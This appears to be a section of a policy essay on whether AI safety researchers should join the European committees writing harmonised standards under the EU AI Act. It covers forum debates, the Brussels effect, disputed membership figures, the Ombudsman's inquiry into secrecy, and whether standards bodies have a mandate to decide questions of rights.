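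The taskforce could sit within either of two bodies created by the Act: the Scientific Panel, whose tasks include developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models, or the Advisory Forum, of which CEN is a permanent member. Both now exist, although according to Uuk the Forum only adopted its rules of procedure at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026. A taskforce there could replace a leaked benchmark without waiting for a vote of the national standards bodies. But using its tests would not give companies the presumption of conformity, so they would have less reason to use them unless the Code or the AI Office required it.

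## Whether safety researchers can and should shape the standards

Hardly anyone has responded directly to Gil or the lab. An archived EA Forum copy of the lab's recruitment post has no comments. In a June 2023 post about the Parliament's vote, Gil remarked that fairness and transparency were secondary to existential risk in the debate. A reader objected that they should not lose any importance, since lawmakers should deal with problems that already affect people as well as uncertain ones that might be worse. The reader added that a world in which AI kills nobody but gives all the power to one rich person would not be very nice either. Gil replied that this was still the EU, so those concerns would not disappear, and that protecting democracy had been a main theme when the speakers discussed biometric surveillance.

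Gil was right about the EU's priorities. The standards the Commission has ordered are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and existential risk has become a minor concern. Others have argued at more length about whether safety researchers should join the committees, mostly without mentioning the lab.

### One more expert on the committee

Trevor Levin made a case much like the lab's in a post on the EA Forum and LessWrong in December 2023, shortly after EU negotiators agreed on the Act. Levin worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy but disclaimed expertise in EU policy. Levin argued that the Act's effect would depend on details that standards bodies and regulators had yet to write. The Act might give developers strong reasons to be careful, or it might be too vague, fall under industry's control, be delayed by lawsuits, or become so burdensome that AI companies left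 the EU.

Levin therefore suggested joining the standards bodies. Their members tend to be industry lobbyists and civil society representatives, and the latter have a huge range of priorities. Very few of them focus on the safety of the most advanced models, so one more person who does could make a big difference.

But JTC 21 may have few such specialists because the committee has little for them to do. Levin guessed that JTC 21 or similar bodies would work out the detailed duties for advanced models. That task went instead to the Code of Practice, and the committee was left with high-risk systems.

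Levin also suggested working for the AI Office, because technology regulators struggle to recruit people with technical knowledge. This advice has held up better, because the European Commission has decided to assess the AI standards with its own staff, mainly from the AI Office, instead of the outside consultants it can use for such reviews. A safety researcher there could not draft a standard, but could help decide whether a finished one is good enough, and could also work on the models that most worry the AI Standards Lab.

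An anonymous commenter thought Levin had overlooked public advocacy. In November 2023 France and Germany, lobbied by the AI companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had tried to keep foundation models out of the Act. Spain led the governments that wanted them included. Well-known figures such as the physicist Max Tegmark also campaigned, through open letters, newspaper articles and private lobbying. The commenter admitted that the effect of any one campaign is hard to know, but found it plausible that many readers would achieve more through advocacy than through research or policy work.

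Levin agreed that advocacy had mattered and that the safety community neglected its more ambitious forms, but doubted that people should have given up policy research or work in Brussels for it. In a later comment, Levin advised people to choose whatever they could do really well, and worried about short-term victories won with bad arguments. Levin also thought that some of the most useful advocacy looks a lot like research. The lab's catalogue is a fair example of the work Levin described, which takes an idea that only specialists understand and explains it clearly enough for policymakers and academics to use or criticise.

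The right choice also depends on the stage of the process. A campaign could help decide whether the Act covered foundation models, but it can hardly decide how a working group words a test for contaminated benchmarks, especially when outsiders can't see the draft. Now that the Act is in force, the commenter's argument is weaker for the standards JTC 21 is already writing. It still holds for advanced models, because someone would first have to persuade the Commission to request a standard for them.

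### Leverage over foreign developers

Most of the leading AI developers are outside the EU, so the value of this work depends partly on whether they follow EU rules. Levin thought the EU had moderate leverage because it makes up about 17% of the world economy. Companies would probably comply with rules that made sense and weren't terribly costly, but might go to court or leave if the rules were badly designed. European regulators could therefore impose some burdens on developers, which they should choose carefully, but could not pause AI development on their own.

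Levin expected rules about training to have the widest effect. A company can offer one chatbot in the EU and a less restricted one elsewhere, but is unlikely to pay to train two entirely separate models. By this reasoning, much of JTC 21's work will have a limited effect abroad. An American company that sells software for ranking job applicants could add the required logs and human oversight to its European version and leave the American one unchanged. The Code of Practice is more likely to have an effect abroad because it deals with the models themselves.

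In another exchange under the post, a commenter asked why the agreement had made Levin keener on EU work, since the Act was now mostly settled while the American approach was still open. Levin replied that the Act delegated "tons of very important detail" to standards bodies and national authorities. Both had a point, because the agreement had given the EU more leverage over companies but left individuals only those details to influence.

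An earlier EA Forum post, *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, makes the answer depend on how fast AI develops. It deals with the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules outside the EU as well. Microsoft, for example, applied the EU's data protection rules to its services worldwide. The post takes five conditions for the effect from a book by the legal scholar Anu Bradford:

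- The EU wants to regulate the subject.
- Its market is large enough to be worth the cost of compliance.
- Its institutions have the capacity and the mandate to regulate.
- The companies or people affected cannot easily escape by moving elsewhere.
- Companies cannot cheaply make one version for the EU and another for everyone else.

The post argues that all five conditions hold if private companies improve AI in small steps, but that three fail if governments and a few companies race for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. In that race, the prize is worth more than the European market, EU governments block rules that conflict with their national interests, and developers move away or lose to others who have moved. The author concedes that the two scenarios combine factors that could vary independently, such as the speed of progress and who leads it. A commenter doubted that companies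 would resist so strongly, since managers and shareholders who worry about losing control of their systems might welcome competent regulation.

The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026 suggest that the EU still has some influence over American developers. But those questions concern the Act's rules for models, which the AI Office can enforce without a harmonised standard. In a fast AI race, standards would probably lose their value before any other EU instrument, because they take years to write.

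### Who takes part, and who gets their way

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as taking part. It added a few names from sources such as conference profiles, and interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards.

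The search produced 143 names. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). More than half of the corporate members represented European companies, but the foreign companies Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. It sees no reason to expect a bias, but consultants have a reason to advertise such work on LinkedIn, so the search may have overcounted them. The European Commission put the membership at more than 200 in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), so the list is missing many people. If the membership was exactly 200 and all 143 names were correct, the true share for companies and consultancies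 could be from 39% to 68%.

The officials nevertheless conceded that industry had a majority. They called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and added that far more experts on law and fundamental rights were taking part than in other product safety work.

A year later, however, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which the European Trade Union Confederation leads, had sent to the members in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission did not give the number of replies.

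The two counts may differ because the membership changed or because they classified consultants differently. If some consultants described themselves as independents, they would count as independent in the questionnaire but as corporate in the campaign group's figures. If the 24 consultants are not counted as corporate, the corporate share of the 143 names falls from 55% to 38%. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who pays for the work, which consultants do not have to disclose.

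In a reply that the European Commission forwarded to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC emphasised that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They did not discuss the balance of members.

The balance is worse in the national committees, whose delegations cast the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the AI committees in France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A multinational can join several of these committees through its offices in different countries. One expert recalled that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

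For an individual researcher, though, the number of active members may matter more. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, a researcher with time to draft could have far more than a 1-in-200 share of the influence. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, said a draft often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and shape the draft from the start. Safety researchers could use the lab's ready-made text in the same way.

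The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that the Commission later ruled unsuitable for the Act, is a better test of influence than the headcounts. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committees, large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it for quality management. Other experts objected that it dealt with an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The committee agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The companies did not get the standard they wanted, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

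The same expert said the international definition of risk, which would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit, went unchallenged until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. In both disputes, the critics could point to the Act and had the Commission on their side. A safety researcher with evidence of a well-documented failure mode in hiring software could also point to the Act, but one who wanted JTC 21 to address deception by advanced models would have much less of it to cite.

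Participation also takes a lot of time. A member from a nonprofit waited nine months to get access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that consolidating everyone's feedback while attending the meetings is a full-time job. According to the European Commission, the Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work. The lab's total funding of more than $1 million is therefore quite large for a public-interest group in this field, although it is small compared with what several multinationals could spend.

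Standards can also burden smaller AI companies. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how they were dealing with the planned standards. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI policy site, says that implementing a single standard realistically takes 6 to 12 months and that the timelines at the time were unrealistic for most organisations. One of the two organisations behind the study was the German AI Association, an industry group, and companies have an interest in stressing the burden. Still, every test that a safety researcher adds to a standard takes up a provider's time, which a large company can spare more easily than a start-up.

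Nobody seems to have traced a safety researcher's proposal from a JTC 21 meeting to a clause in a published standard. The participation studies make it plausible that such a proposal could succeed, especially on a subject the Act clearly covers, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### The complaint about secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, to make consultants name their clients, and to ensure a better balance of interests. It based these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

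Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad choices about how people should design and use high-risk systems. The Commission had earlier denied responsibility for the content of standards or the way the two bodies produce them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with EU case law, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

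The European Commission accepted the duty to monitor but rejected the proposed rules. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission argued that applying this condition to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers and their technical knowledge. It also argued that disclosing the preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Even the committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's affiliation.

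In the November 2026 decision, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but suggested several ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

The campaign group's argument was about companies, but it also applies to the lab. If the lab placed an analyst on JTC 21, the platform would show the analyst's national body but not the lab or its American funder. A reader of the finished standard could not tell which passages came from people worried about existential risk. It helps that the lab has published its catalogue and describes its aims openly, but safety researchers who want the public to trust their contributions have good reason to support disclosing affiliations.

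### Who should decide what is acceptable

Better disclosure and a better balance of members would not satisfy every critic. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that standards bodies have neither the expertise nor the mandate to settle questions of rights, and that wider participation alone may not fix this. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that the institute has also pointed to ambiguous wording in the Act, such as "acceptable" risk in Article 9.

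Such wording matters more here than in older product laws. Corporate Europe Observatory cites Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as proof of compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards covered matters such as whether a toy catches fire. Giorgi asked how anyone could translate human rights into technical terms, and Shrishak warned that a company could complete every prescribed step against bias and still sell a system that discriminates. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) also warns that the Act's reliance on standards could shift regulatory power to private actors and weaken democratic oversight.

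The European Commission replied to the campaign group by pointing to its own final review and to the right of member states and the European Parliament to object. These are real safeguards against a standard that contradicts the law, but they are weaker where the law is vague, because many levels of remaining risk might count as "acceptable".

The two parts of the institute's objection, that committees lack expertise and that they lack a mandate, have different consequences for safety researchers. Committees can recruit people with the expertise they lack, although for questions of rights they need lawyers and representatives of those affected more than machine learning researchers. Recruiting cannot give committees a mandate. A researcher may know how to measure whether hiring software marks down people with gaps in their employment, but that knowledge does not give the researcher authority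 to decide how much of this effect job applicants should have to accept.

So the objection is mainly an argument against the legislators' decision to leave such questions to standards. It gives safety researchers little reason to stay away, because their absence would not return these questions to Parliament. The other members would still decide them, with less knowledge of how AI systems fail.

It does, however, affect what researchers should do once they have joined. Their expertise qualifies them to describe failures, design tests and point out that a proposed test doesn't work. It gives them a much weaker claim to set the acceptable level of harm, which the lab's catalogue sensibly leaves open. This makes Holtman's idea that experts can block a system by withholding their agreement harder to defend. Experts who refuse because no reliable test exists are making a technical judgement. But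 if they have a reliable test and refuse because they consider the remaining risk too high, they are making a political decision that they weren't elected to make.

Joining may also have a political downside. When Corporate Europe Observatory questioned whether private bodies should handle fundamental rights, the Commission cited the participation of civil society groups and rights experts as evidence that it had addressed the problem. Safety researchers who join could likewise make it easier for the EU to leave the next set of political questions to a standards committee. They can reduce that risk by stating publicly which decisions they think the committee should not make.
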